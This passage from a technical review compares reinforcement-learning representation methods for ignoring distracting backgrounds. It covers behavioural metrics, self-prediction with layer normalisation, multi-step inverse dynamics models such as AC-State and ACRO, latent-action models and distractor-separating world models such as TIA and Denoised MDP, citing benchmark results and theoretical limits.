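- **RAP** (Reducing Approximation Gap) corrects the reward difference for randomness in the agent's own actions. In the earlier example of an agent that picks up half of all oranges, DBC's sampled reward difference averages 0.5 instead of 0. RAP subtracts the variance of each reward from the average squared difference, which gives √(0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25) = 0.

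The methods also differ in what they train besides the metric. RAP and both versions of DBC use reward prediction and self-prediction, SimSR uses only self-prediction, and MICo uses neither. DBC, as tested here, is therefore close to DeepMDP with a metric loss added, so comparing the two is especially useful.

### How the seven agents scored

All the tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, where the maximum return is 1,000. In 20 tasks the agent received state variables such as joint angles, plus random numbers redrawn at every step. Ten versions of this noise varied either the number of added values (2 to 128) or their standard deviation (0.2 to 8). In the other 14 tasks the agent received images with one of six backgrounds: plain, a grey or coloured still image, a grey or coloured video, or random values for every background pixel. The background filled between 93% and 99.7% of the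 image.

That makes 284 configurations. Another 30 used a random matrix to mix the state variables with the noise, and the last 56 tested the image-based agents on backgrounds they had not seen. Luo and colleagues ran each state-based configuration 12 times and each image-based one five times, for about two million steps.

These are the average returns across tasks for the strongest state noise and for four of the image backgrounds, all in-distribution:

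| Method | States, strongest noise | Plain background | Grey video | Coloured video | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 502 | 675 | 654 | 645 | 497 |
| DeepMDP | 506 | 699 | 661 | 560 | 529 |
| DBC | 304 | 513 | 288 | 259 | 384 |
| DBC with size limit | 642 | 692 | 481 | 470 | 465 |
| MICo | 552 | 707 | 709 | 695 | 526 |
| RAP | 469 | 801 | 726 | 618 | 618 |
| SimSR | 843 | 675 | 649 | 615 | 564 |

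DBC scored lowest in every column, even with a plain background, where there was nothing to filter out. With grey videos it scored less than half as much as DeepMDP, although it also used DeepMDP's two prediction losses. Limiting the size of the representations restored much of the lost performance, which fits the earlier diagnosis that DBC's distances can grow without limit. But this version still scored lower than DeepMDP on all four image backgrounds.

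Other metric methods did rank first in the table. RAP had the highest average on three of the image backgrounds, but its metric probably contributed little to that result. RAP measures distance with one term for the lengths of the two vectors and another for the angle between them. In the published settings, the weight on the angle is one millionth, so the distance depends almost entirely on the lengths. Luo and colleagues kept these settings and remark that such a small weight "almost disables metric learning". RAP also used a representation with more dimensions and different learning rates from most of the other agents.

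A single task can change these averages substantially. With grey videos, RAP scored 972 and SAC scored 314 at reaching a target with a two-jointed arm, which accounts for 47 of the 72 points between their averages. Each image task also had only five runs, and the 95% intervals on individual tasks often span several hundred points. The order of the middle methods therefore means little, though DBC's last place is much more certain.

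### Layer normalisation closes the gap

SimSR's lead on state variables is harder to dismiss. It averaged 843 under the strongest noise, 201 points ahead of the next method. But SimSR was also the only agent in that test to combine self-prediction with a representation of fixed length. When Luo and colleagues removed the self-prediction loss from a simplified SimSR, its performance fell so far that they call that loss crucial.

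They then gave the other agents a comparable form of normalisation. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift, which keeps the representation's size roughly constant. The image encoders had it from the start, following common practice, but most of the state encoders did not. These are the average returns on six state-based tasks with the strongest noise:

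| Method | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | 226 | 312 |
| DBC with size limit | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | 776 | 772 |

With layer normalisation, DeepMDP matched SimSR without using a metric. Its return rose from 348 to 776 on walker/run, in which a two-legged robot learns to run, and from 168 to 926 on the harder of two tasks in which a robot finger turns an object. Normalisation alone was not enough, since SAC with it reached only 546. DBC with layer normalisation had everything DeepMDP had plus the metric loss, but scored 312. DBC's metric therefore seems to have interfered with learning in this implementation.

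The state tasks became much harder when the random matrix mixed every state variable with the noise, so that no input was clean. Every agent's return dropped markedly as the noise grew, even with layer normalisation. DeepMDP and SimSR were the most robust.

Removing normalisation from the image encoders also caused a large drop in performance for all the methods. Earlier papers on metric learning had mostly used normalisation without testing what it contributed, so part of the success they reported may be due to this standard network component.

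### Measuring the metric loss by itself

Returns give only indirect evidence about what an encoder has discarded. Luo and colleagues therefore introduced the denoising factor, which compares distances between representations. For each observation that the agent meets, they generate 16 positive examples, with the same task state but different noise, and 16 negative examples, drawn at random from what the agent sees. Pos and Neg are the average distances from the original observation's representation to those of the two groups, and the factor is

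(Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

Suppose the representations of two images of a robot in the same pose against different backgrounds are 2 apart on average, while those of two random images are 10 apart. The factor is then (10 − 2) / (10 + 2) ≈ 0.67. A factor of 1 means noise has no effect on the representation. At 0, changing only the noise moves the representation as far as changing the whole scene.

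An encoder can have a high factor even if it discards information the task needs. For example, one that recorded only whether the robot had fallen over would score 1, because noise would never affect its output, but no policy could learn to run using only that output. The factor also depends on which states the agent visits, so the factors of two agents with different policies are not strictly comparable.

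To deal with the second problem, the researchers tested the metric loss in isolation. A SAC agent with its own encoder collects the data, and a separate encoder learns from that data using only the metric loss, without the critic or prediction losses. The separate encoder doesn't influence the agent's behaviour, so every method learns from similar experience.

On the six state-based tasks, training the separate encoder with metric losses alone produced some denoising. Self-prediction alone generally produced more, and adding reward prediction to it made little difference. Layer normalisation raised the denoising factor substantially for the prediction losses but only modestly for the metric losses. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally brought no improvement.

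MICo's factor stayed low throughout, as expected from its definition. MICo allows a state to have a nonzero distance from itself, so two views of that state need not share a representation. Yet MICo had the best average return with coloured videos. A policy can evidently do well on a representation that still carries a lot of noise, at least when it has trained with that kind of noise.

### Why the grey-video test proves little

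In *Policy-Independent Behavioral Metric-Based Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Zhang and Yu attribute the popularity of behavioural metrics to their ability to filter out irrelevant information "in theory". The theory is sound for the exact bisimulation metric, but the practical evidence for the approximations came largely from one kind of experiment, in which researchers trained an agent with greyscale natural videos behind the robot, tested it with other greyscale videos, and reported the return.

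Ordinary SAC nearly passes that test as well. Its average return was 675 with a plain background and 654 with grey videos, while DeepMDP's fell from 699 to 661. SAC's return also dropped little when the test videos were new. A good score in this setting is therefore weak evidence that an encoder has learned to filter noise, and even weaker evidence that it learned to do so because of a metric. Luo and colleagues note that some earlier papers showed coloured backgrounds in their illustrations but used grey ones in the experiments.

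All the agents trained on several clips of driving scenes and were then tested on clips from a separate set. Their return dropped considerably more with colour videos than with grey ones. Random pixels, which few studies of metric learning had tried, were the hardest background to learn with during training. Luo and colleagues had not expected this and do not identify the reason.

Every method struggled when it was trained with one still image as the background and tested with another. The background never changed during training, so the agent had no evidence that it could, and the encoder could treat the image in any way without affecting its training loss. Bisimulation theory does not help here because its guarantees assume correct distances for unseen images too. Videos show the same pose against many backgrounds, and with grey videos that variety was enough even for SAC.

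The results cast more doubt on earlier papers' explanation for their agents' robustness than on the robustness itself. Agents with metric losses often coped with new videos, but so did agents without them, and with faster training updates. On images, one update took DeepMDP 1.44 times as long as SAC, compared with 2.03 times for DBC and 2.20 for RAP.

The findings may not extend to other settings. All the tasks involve continuous control, mainly of walking, swinging and reaching robots, and every agent was built on SAC. The researchers also kept each method's published settings, which its designers had tuned for images with plain or grey backgrounds. This may partly explain DBC's trouble with state variables.

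A larger gap, as far as spurious features are concerned, is that every setting fits the exogenous block MDP, so the background never indicated which action would earn reward. Self-prediction offers no obvious protection against a feature like the room colour, which is very easy to predict because it stays the same from one step to the next. If the colour also predicts the reward, both of DeepMDP's losses favour keeping it.

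### The 2021 audit and the evidence since

Part of this result had appeared four years earlier. In *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control*, Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021) added reward prediction and prediction of the next representation to SAC, much as DeepMDP does, and tested the agent on six control tasks with videos in the background. The agent outperformed DBC, but they took DBC's scores from its original paper instead of rerunning it, so differences in set-up could have contributed to the gap. Luo and colleagues ran all seven agents in one codebase, partly because earlier evaluations had reported conflicting results for the same algorithms.

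The two studies differ on which prediction matters more. Tomar and colleagues found that the representation collapsed without reward prediction, while removing self-prediction, the prediction of the next representation, caused only a slight dip on most tasks. In the isolated test of 2025, self-prediction accounted for most of the benefit and reward prediction added little. Differences between the experiments might explain this. The earlier one measured returns on images, with the encoder and policy learning together, and the later one measured denoising on state variables. Luo and colleagues also used a slowly updated copy of the encoder as the target for self-prediction, which may make collapse less likely.

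Tomar and colleagues also found that performance fell significantly when they replaced the small reward network with a purely linear one. They suggest this is because the reward for running depends mostly on how the robot's centre of mass moves, while choosing good actions requires the position and speed of every joint. A linear predictor pushes the representation towards information about the centre of mass, whereas an extra layer leaves room for information about the joints. They also expected the representation to collapse when rewards are sparse, as it can in DBC.

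No one seems to have directly replicated the 2025 study yet, and work on metrics has continued. Roh and colleagues measured PAMD's gains against versions of DBC, which now look like weak baselines. The case for a newer metric would be stronger if it beat DeepMDP with layer normalisation, or raised the denoising factor of an encoder that already uses self-prediction. Luo and colleagues suggest designing metrics to work alongside layer normalisation and self-prediction.

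The nearest thing to a follow-up is the 2026 paper by Freed and colleagues, which uses six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, where the video background, the robot's colour and the camera position all change. They trained agents for 500,000 steps, then tested them with new videos. DBC came last of the ten existing methods, with an average return of 68.

Their own method, VIBES, aims at bisimulation without using a distance. It trains a world model to predict the reward and the next representation. A second network, the adversary, also predicts the next representation, but from the full history of observations and actions. Whenever the adversary predicts better, the encoder must have discarded useful information, and training pushes it to restore that information. To limit what the encoder can store, VIBES fixes the length of the encoder's average output at 1 and adds a fixed amount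 of random noise.

VIBES averaged 701, the highest score. Without the adversary, it is essentially reward prediction and self-prediction with limited capacity, and it still averaged 606. This supports the idea that the two prediction losses can account for much of the performance in a harder setting and with a different kind of agent. But HRSSM, a rival world-model method that does draw on bisimulation, scored 599, which is within the margin of error of 606. DBC's failures therefore do not show that all bisimulation-based methods perform poorly.

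## Learning from actions without rewards: inverse dynamics

Bisimulation and DeepMDP use rewards to determine what an encoder should keep. The encoder learns little when rewards are rare, and a feature that only correlates with reward can mislead it. Inverse dynamics models learn instead from the agent's actions, which recorded experience usually includes. Such a model receives two observations and predicts which action the agent took between them. A background that moves independently of the agent doesn't help with this prediction, so a compact encoder can drop it without using rewards or labels.

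### Why the background cancels out

Suppose the agent in the park steps left or right with equal probability, and a duck swims to a new spot with probability 0.3 either way. The next image shows the duck in its new spot and the agent one place further right. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the agent stepped right is

(0.5 × 1 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 × 0.3) = 1

The duck's 0.3 appears in every term and cancels. Efroni and colleagues proved that this happens for any noise in an exogenous block MDP if the policy ignores the noise. If the agent tended to step towards the duck, the two 0.5s would depend on the duck's position, which would then help to predict the action.

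The proof shows that an encoder can drop the background, but it doesn't guarantee that the encoder will do so. As with DeepMDP's prediction losses, something else has to make the representation compact.

### Where one-step prediction merges states

An encoder trained to predict the action between consecutive observations can also discard too much. Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of six squares with a wall at each end, and stays in place when it pushes against a wall. The encoder gives squares 1 and 4 the code A, squares 2 and 5 the code B, and squares 3 and 6 the code C. Moving right always produces A→B, B→C or C→A, and moving left produces the reverse. At the walls, pushing left produces A→A and pushing right produces C→C. Each of these transitions corresponds to only one action, so the action can be predicted perfectly, even though square 1, at the left end, has the same code as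 square 4, in the middle.

Predicting the agent's first action from its starting square and its square two steps later requires different codes for squares 1 and 4. Starting from square 2, the agent is on square 1 after two steps only if it went left first, and on square 4 only if it went right first.

In *Uniqueness and Complexity of Inverse MDP Models*, Hutter and Hansen (2022) asked more generally whether a one-step inverse model and the policy determine the multi-step inverse model or the environment's dynamics. Their answers were "complicated" and "sometimes".

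### PPE: predicting the whole path

Efroni and colleagues' own method, Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), predicts a whole sequence of actions, or path, from the observation at its end. For each time step, it does the following:

1. It extends every path kept from the previous step by each possible action.
2. It repeatedly picks one of these paths at random, follows it from the start and records the final observation.
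3. It trains a classifier to name the path from that observation.
4. If the classifier gives two paths nearly the same probability on the recorded observations, PPE concludes that they lead to the same state and deletes one.

In the corridor, "left, right" and "right, left" both take the agent from square 2 back to square 2. The classifier cannot tell these paths apart, so PPE keeps only one. A moving background does not help the classifier, because the agent fixes each path in advance without reacting to what it sees. At the end, PPE has one path to each state the agent can reach at each time step, and the classifier also serves as an encoder.

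The number of episodes PPE needs grows in proportion to

S²A²H × ln(|F|SAH / δ)

where S is the number of task states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode, |F| the number of classifiers the learner can choose from, and δ the permitted probability of failure. The number of noise states does not appear, so 10,000 arrangements of ducks add nothing directly to the cost.

The guarantee requires the task's dynamics and starting state to be within 1/(4SH) of deterministic, where S is the number of states, H is the number of steps, and distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. With 100 states and 20 steps, the limit is 1/8,000. An action could have an unexpected result at most about once in 16,000 attempts, which is much stricter than "near-deterministic" suggests.

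Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on a combination lock with ten actions at every step, where one wrong action rules out the reward. PPE solved locks of up to 40 steps. PPO with an exploration bonus solved locks of up to ten steps, while a one-step inverse method and a bisimulation agent failed even at five steps.

### AC-State: a small set of codes

PPE restarts from nearly the same state each episode and learns a separate encoder for each time step. Alex Lamb and colleagues removed both restrictions in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*. Their method, AC-State, looks for the control-endogenous state, which contains what the agent can affect and whatever alters the effect of its actions, such as an obstacle. It can learn from one long run. The loss for an action aₜ is

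−log P(aₜ | f(xₜ), f(xₜ₊ₖ), k)

where f is the encoder and k is a random number of steps between 1 and a limit K. The model predicts only the first action on the way to the later observation.

Many encoders can minimise this loss, including one that keeps the whole image, so the theory selects the one with the fewest distinct outputs. In practice, AC-State uses an information bottleneck to penalise the amount of information in the encoder's output, then replaces that output with the nearest entry in a short learned list of codes, each of which serves as a state. The agent counts transitions between codes to build a map, then plans routes on it.

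Lamb and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm that moved at random among nine positions for six hours. A television, flashing lights, a colour-changing lamp and bobbing toy birds filled the background. Afterwards, a separate network tried to read the arm's true position from each method's representation. The researchers also measured errors in the learned map:

| Method | Position accuracy | Error in the map |
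|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 20.8% | 82.2% |
| Predicting the next image | 21.3% | 76.4% |
| Contrastive learning | 33.1% | 66.1% |
| One-step inverse | 86.8% | 16.6% |
| AC-State | 99.8% | 0.5% |

The one-step model ignored the television, but it merged the three positions in the middle row, as the theory predicts for that arrangement of walls. The autoencoder merged positions that looked alike. Although the researchers moved or removed some distractors in the last half hour of data collection, the experiment mainly shows that AC-State can filter distractors it has trained with.

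In another test, each image showed nine mazes with one agent in each. AC-State received the actions of only one agent and recovered all 68 of its positions while ignoring the other eight agents. The map was perfect with a limit of 80 codes but had an error of 4.4% with a limit of 70, even though 70 codes were enough to cover the 68 true states.

### ACRO: learning from recordings

A list of codes does not suit a robot whose joints move continuously. *Principled Offline RL in the Presence of Rich Exogenous Information* (Islam, Tomar and colleagues, 2022), the published version of *Agent-Controller Representations*, dropped both the list and the bottleneck. Its method, ACRO, trains an encoder on recorded images and actions, freezes it, and then trains a policy on the recorded rewards. Without a bottleneck, the objective does not force the encoder to discard the background, but images from a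 decoder trained on the representation still showed the robot's pose and little of the background.

On 12 datasets with plain backgrounds, ACRO's average return was 416, compared with 364 for the best of five other methods, so part of its advantage was unrelated to distractors. ACRO also did best when the distractors were still images, videos or eight other robots.

Islam and colleagues then compared ACRO with one-step prediction and with predicting the action from the current observation alone, which is known as behaviour cloning:

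| Source of the recordings | ACRO | One step | Current observation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 83 | 95 | 0.5 |
| An agent still learning | 229 | 241 | 229 |
| An expert | 526 | 188 | 497 |

Looking several steps ahead made a clear difference only on expert data, where behaviour cloning did nearly as well. If the recordings come from a single deterministic policy, the two methods are equivalent, because the current state already determines the action. ACRO's strength was working reasonably well with all three sources.

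Islam and colleagues also prove that keeping part of the noise can be worse for offline learning than keeping none. For example, a background lamp might blink in some episodes and stay steady in others. An encoder that records whether the lamp is on, but not whether it is blinking, cannot represent how an estimate based on the lamp should change at the next step. Standard convergence proofs for offline methods require the encoder to be able to represent every such update.

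### When looking further ahead is not enough

Lamb and colleagues claimed that AC-State finds the correct states if K is at least D, the largest number of steps the agent needs to get from any task state to any other. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) showed that this is wrong. To separate two states, the method needs a common starting point from which the agent can reach either one in the same number of steps, because it can tell them apart by the agent's first action only in that case.

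Their counterexample has four states, including a junction where the agent chooses between a two-step loop and a three-step loop. The agent can get from any state to any other within three steps, but for one pair of states, no starting state reaches both in the same number of steps until the fourth step. With K = 3, AC-State merges that pair. Levine and colleagues prove that K = 2D² + D is always enough if such a number of steps exists. With D = 10, this means looking 210 steps ahead instead of ten.

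In a periodic environment, the agent may be unable to reach two given states in the same number of steps from the same start. Suppose the corridor's six squares form a ring, and every action moves the agent one square. The agent then alternates between odd and even squares, so it can never reach squares 1 and 4 in the same number of steps, and no value of K separates them.

The repair, ACDF, adds a second loss for predicting the next code from the current code and the action. If two merged states lead to different codes under the same action, this prediction fails and the encoder has to separate them. On a periodic maze with image observations, ACDF succeeded in 19 of 20 training runs and AC-State in one. Both succeeded in all 20 runs on an ordinary maze. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that these failures are in some sense edge cases, since K = D is sufficient if the agent can stay put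 in even one state.

Even ACDF leaves squares in the ring merged. The three codes A, B and C predict one another perfectly, and the switch between odd and even happens whatever the agent does, so it counts as noise under the theory. Lamb and colleagues use this ring to illustrate the failure of one-step prediction, but their multi-step loss does not separate the squares either. The missing information matters for an agent rewarded only on square 1.

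### What the guarantees assume

Each of the main assumptions rules out a different kind of failure:

- The task part must respond almost deterministically to actions. If a step to the right lands on either of two squares by chance, both squares point to the same action, and the encoder may merge them.
- The noise must be independent of the actions. A driver who brakes at the sight of a particular billboard makes the billboard useful for predicting braking. An agent that explores using its own imperfect encoder can create the same problem.
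- The data must cover the task states and contain different actions in each. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) makes the related point that a model learns about the effects of actions only as far as actions vary in the same state. Random actions provide variety but may not reach far. When a third of actions sent the maze agent back to the start, a random policy reached no more than a quarter of the maze, while planning towards rarely visited codes reached all of it.

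AC-State's theory also requires a finite number of states and a route between any two of them, so it excludes environments where damage can be irreversible. Recent work often does not meet such conditions. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), for example, uses one-step prediction with continuous states and actions and no limit on the encoder's outputs, and notes that the existing multi-step guarantees do not cover this setting.

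### The missing goal marker

A more basic problem is that, even when all these assumptions hold, the reward may depend on something the agent cannot affect. If a robot arm has to touch a marker that appears in a new place each episode, random movements carry no information about the marker. A compact encoder trained on those movements will drop the marker's position, which the policy needs to reach it. The theory excludes this case because no action takes the agent from a state with the marker on the left to one with the marker on the right.

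In the example of the oranges in blue rooms, if the agent picks up fruit at random, room colour does not help to predict its actions, even if colour predicts reward perfectly. Inverse dynamics, unlike reward prediction, therefore does not train the encoder to keep this spurious feature. But the encoder also loses the type of fruit, as it would in Liu and colleagues' randomised test.

Less information is lost about objects that the agent can move. In a grid world where the agent could push or pull a block, ACRO's representation kept the block's position. Islam and colleagues add that two consecutive joint positions are enough for one-step prediction, but predicting how a robot hand will reach for an object several steps ahead requires knowing where the object is.

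Recordings of an agent that already heads for the marker would also help, since the marker then predicts the agent's actions. But if the recorded agent chose its actions by room colour, colour would predict them too, which would bring back the original danger of relying on a spurious feature.

PPE can also handle rewards that depend on the noise part, because it produces exploration paths as well as an encoder. Efroni and colleagues show that an agent can use these paths to learn a policy directly from the raw observations. The number of episodes it needs still does not depend on the number of noise states.

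### Learning from video without actions

Most video comes without a record of anyone's actions. Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, examined three ways to train an encoder on it:

- autoencoding, which reconstructs the current frame;
- forward modelling, which predicts a later frame;
- temporal contrastive learning, which judges whether two frames come from the same video, a given number of steps apart.

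When noise is independent from frame to frame, like static on a screen, the current noise does not help predict later frames. Misra and colleagues prove that forward modelling and contrastive learning then recover the task state, if the videos cover all the states, the states differ enough in what follows them, and the policies that produced the videos ignore the noise. The number of episodes needed for later reinforcement learning does not grow with the complexity of the encoder. They have no such proof for autoencoding, which did well in a shooting game but not in a grid world.

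Persistent noise, like the ducks, is much harder because it also predicts later frames. In the nine-maze example, a video without recorded actions doesn't show which maze the future agent will control, so a safe encoder has to represent the positions of all nine agents. With 68 positions in each maze, there are 68⁹, or about 31 million billion, combinations, whereas 68 codes are enough when actions are recorded.

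Misra and colleagues use this idea to prove a lower bound. For any method that learns a frozen encoder from video, there is an environment where the resulting policy falls short of the best possible return by more than ε, unless the encoder has more than 2^(1/(4ε) − 1) outputs. For ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 17 million outputs. Neither more video nor more practice with the frozen encoder helps. Methods with access to actions can solve the same environments efficiently.

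The bound concerns the worst case, and ordinary videos may be easier. In experiments with ten diamonds drifting across the image, forward modelling still supported some learning, though its performance fell as the diamonds grew. Contrastive learning failed completely, probably because the diamonds' predictable motion was enough to match the frames. ACRO, which used the actions, still did well.

### Latent-action models on distracting video

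Latent-action models try to recover the missing actions by inferring a "latent action" that helps predict the second of two frames from the first. In LAPO, a common design, a policy then learns to imitate the latent actions, and a decoder learns from a small set of labelled recordings to translate latent actions into real ones.

AC-State's bottleneck helps remove the background because the model has limited capacity and must predict real actions. LAPO instead predicts the next frame, so its bottleneck favours whatever explains most of the change in the image. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) connects a linear version of such models to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. If a background video changes the pixels more than the robot does, the latent action may describe the video.

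*Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four simulated robots with video backgrounds, changing robot colours and a shaking camera. LAPO did worse than simply imitating the few labelled recordings. The paper's modified version, LAOM, infers latent actions across several steps, predicts representations instead of pixels, trains on randomly altered images, and expands the latent action from 128 numbers to 8,192. A linear model could then recover the real actions eight times as accurately, but the policy's performance only doubled. The larger latent actions contained the real ones along with much of the background, which the policy also had to imitate.

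Using the labels earlier, during LAOM's own training, helped much more. When LAOM learned to predict the real actions for about 2.5% of the data, the policy reached 44% of the return of one trained on all the labels. LAOM with labels also predicted actions better on unseen background videos than an inverse model trained on the same few labels. But its encoder stored the background, while a multi-step inverse model discarded both the background and the robot's colour. In these experiments, discarding familiar distractors therefore did not ensure coping with new ones. The small number of labelled recordings may have limited the inverse model.

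The benefit of labels had limits. When Nikulin and colleagues trained LAOM on three kinds of robot and adapted it to a fourth, it did no better than an agent trained from scratch to imitate the fourth robot's labelled recordings. They also used the real actions from the whole dataset to choose each latent-action model's settings, which would be impossible with ordinary video.

Researchers disagree about whether latent actions should be discrete. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation of why discrete latent actions work well in practice, but Nikulin and colleagues found that they did worse than continuous ones, even without distractors. The conflict may arise partly because Nikulin and colleagues used robots whose real actions were continuous, whereas LAPO was originally tested on tasks with discrete actions.

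Other researchers have looked for substitutes for action labels. *Segment to Focus* (2026) aims to restore the quality of latent actions without labels during the model's initial training, although its standard pipeline still needs some labels for the final decoder. Lee and colleagues describe another method that uses optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the image moves. But motion alone would not identify the controlled agent among nine identical mazes, where every agent moves the same way.

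## World models that leave out distractors

Latent-action models encode the background because they are trained to reproduce whole frames. *Segment to Focus* shows one of them reproducing the background video, the camera's shaking and the robot's changing colours almost exactly. Many world models are also trained to reproduce whole frames. A world model predicts how the environment will change and what reward the agent will receive, so the agent can practise inside it. If the model also has to predict every pixel, it uses much of its capacity on details that do not matter to the agent.

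### How Dreamer learns

The best-known world-model agents belong to the Dreamer family, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues began in 2019. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, describe its four parts:

- an encoder, which computes the representation sₜ from the current image oₜ, the previous representation and the last action;
- a transition model, which predicts sₜ without seeing the image;
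- a reward model, which predicts the reward from sₜ;
- a decoder, which redraws the image from sₜ.

Training maximises

log q(oₜ | sₜ) + log q(rₜ | sₜ) − β × KL(encoder's sₜ ‖ transition model's sₜ)

An actor and a critic then learn from imagined sequences, in which the transition model takes the place of the environment.

The first term sums the errors over all pixels. If a robot covers 5% of the image and the errors are equally large everywhere, halving the background error improves this term 19 times as much as halving the robot error. The decoder also receives only the current representation, so, as Freed and colleagues point out, the representation has to carry anything from earlier frames that helps to reconstruct the present one, such as the speed of a car in a background video.

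Fu and colleagues trained Dreamer at half, normal and double size to make a simulated Cheetah run. With a plain background, model size hardly affected returns, so even the smallest model had enough capacity for the task. With a video background, returns were much lower and rose with each increase in size.

In *StarWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) examined what such a model stores, using an environment where actions change a shape's form, size and colour but its position jumps at random at every step. DreamerV3 recorded the position almost perfectly, although the position was useless for prediction, and the model's predictions of the form became unreliable over 15 imagined steps. Reconstruction does little harm in simple scenes. In *Contrastive World Models* (2026), Dreamer eventually matched a model trained without reconstruction when backgrounds were plain, but it made little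 progress with natural videos.

### The Distracting Control Suite

Researchers long tested these agents on different sets of distractors, which made results hard to compare. Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *The Distracting Control Suite*, offered a common benchmark. They took six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, left the physics alone and changed three things about the images:

- Natural videos play in the background.
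- The colours of all objects vary.
- The camera moves around the scene, closer or further away, and tilts.

The distractions change only between episodes in the static setting, and also change smoothly during an episode in the dynamic setting. The easy level uses four videos, shifts each colour channel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and turns the camera by up to 9 degrees in each allowed direction. The medium level uses eight videos and doubles the colour and camera ranges.

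The agents of 2021 did poorly even on the easy level. The best average return fell from 836 without distractors to 343 on the easy dynamic level and 103 on the medium one, which was barely better than the return of an agent whose camera faced away from the scene. The distractors also worsened each other's effects. On the medium dynamic level, one of the strongest agents kept 52% of its return with only the camera moving, 91% with only the colours changing and 83% with only the videos. With all three together it kept 13%, although it would have kept 39% if the effects had been independent.

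None of these distractors gives any information about which action will earn a reward, so the suite tests whether an agent can cope with irrelevant changes, not with spurious features.

### Splitting the model into task and distractor parts

One repair keeps the decoder but gives the background somewhere else to go. Fu and colleagues' method, Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), trains two world models side by side. Each draws an image, and a learned mask M, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, combines them:

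final image = M × task image + (1 − M) × distractor image

The task model also learns to predict the reward. A small network tries to predict the reward from the distractor model's representation, and the distractor model learns a representation that makes this prediction inaccurate. The distractor model must also reconstruct the whole image by itself. Without this last loss, it could store nothing while the task model reconstructed the whole image, which would make TIA equivalent to Dreamer. The policy uses only the task model's representation.

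TIA beat Dreamer and DBC on control tasks with video backgrounds, and it handled new videos if it had trained on other natural videos. It performed worse when it was trained with random noise and then tested on natural videos. Its loss weights needed separate tuning for different control tasks. If they were poorly chosen, the distractor model could capture information the policy needed, leaving the policy without it.

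The method assumes that the task and distractor parts evolve independently and that the distractor part carries no information about reward. Because of the second assumption, the method can keep spurious features. If oranges always lie in blue rooms, room colour predicts reward perfectly, so training moves colour out of the distractor model and into the task model, which the policy uses.

The first assumption, independence, fails when distractors affect the task. In one of Fu and colleagues' environments, the agent moves a target block among other blocks, and the researchers turned off collisions between them. With collisions, a distractor block could knock the target off course, so the distractor's position would matter. The researchers concede that independence may be too strong an assumption in that case, but they expect the task model to include blocks that interact strongly with the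 target.

TIA's task model and distractor model can swap roles. *AD3* (2024) tested TIA with distractors that look like the agent, such as a shifted copy of the robot. Training the distractor model to reconstruct the whole image steers it toward the background when the background fills most of the image, but doesn't steer it toward the copy when the copy is as large as the real robot.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, divide information more finely. Their example is a person who opens a curtain to let in sunlight and frightens a bird away:

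| | Affects the reward | Does not affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Curtain | Bird |
| Uncontrollable | Weather | Distant plane |

The full method keeps only the first kind, the curtain. It fits a model with separate parts for the other kinds and adds an extra penalty on the information in the part it keeps. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues used a simpler version that removes whatever the agent cannot control but keeps the bird.

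Discarding the weather is safe only because it adds to the reward independently of the person's actions, so opening the curtain is best in any weather. But when the reward depends on the distance between a robot's hand and a goal marker, the marker's contribution cannot be separated from the hand's, so the marker has to stay in the part that the policy receives as input.

Wang and colleagues compared the three world models on Cheetah, Walker and Reacher-easy, in which an arm with two joints has to reach a randomly placed target. These are the average returns when the policy learned by imagining ahead in the model:

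| Images | Dreamer | TIA | Denoised MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 849 | 770 | 801 |
| Video background | 228 | 407 | 598 |
| Video and a noisy reward sensor | 212 | 261 | 563 |
| Video and a shaking camera | 99 | 152 | 254 |

TIA's mask can separate a robot from its background, but it can't isolate the effect of a shaking camera, which moves both at once. TIA also failed on Reacher-easy with a video background. Wang and colleagues explain that the arm's position alone is a poor predictor of reward when the target may be anywhere, so nothing prevents the distractor model from modeling the arm.

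Denoised MDP cannot discard a distractor that shares a hidden cause with the task. For example, time of day affects both traffic and brightness, so if the task depends on traffic, the model must keep all three. Splitting by controllability also has trouble with objects that pass in front of the task. *CF-JEPA* (2026), which uses such a split for planning, reports that the split works for background noise but cannot handle an object that blocks the view.

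### Dropping reconstruction

The other approach is to remove the decoder. The model then no longer has to store the background, but it also loses most of its training signal. In *RePo*, Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues (2023) note that deleting only the image term from Dreamer gives poor results. Their method trains the representation to predict rewards while keeping the KL term below a limit ε.

The KL term compares the encoder, which sees the new image, with the transition model, which does not, so it measures how much the new image adds that the model could not have predicted. A television behind the robot keeps changing unpredictably, so storing its picture incurs a large KL penalty without helping to predict reward. A wall that stays blue for a whole episode is unpredictable only the first time it appears, so storing its colour adds little to the penalty. If blue walls also went with reward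 in training, the improvement in reward prediction would easily outweigh that penalty, and the model would have reason to keep the colour.

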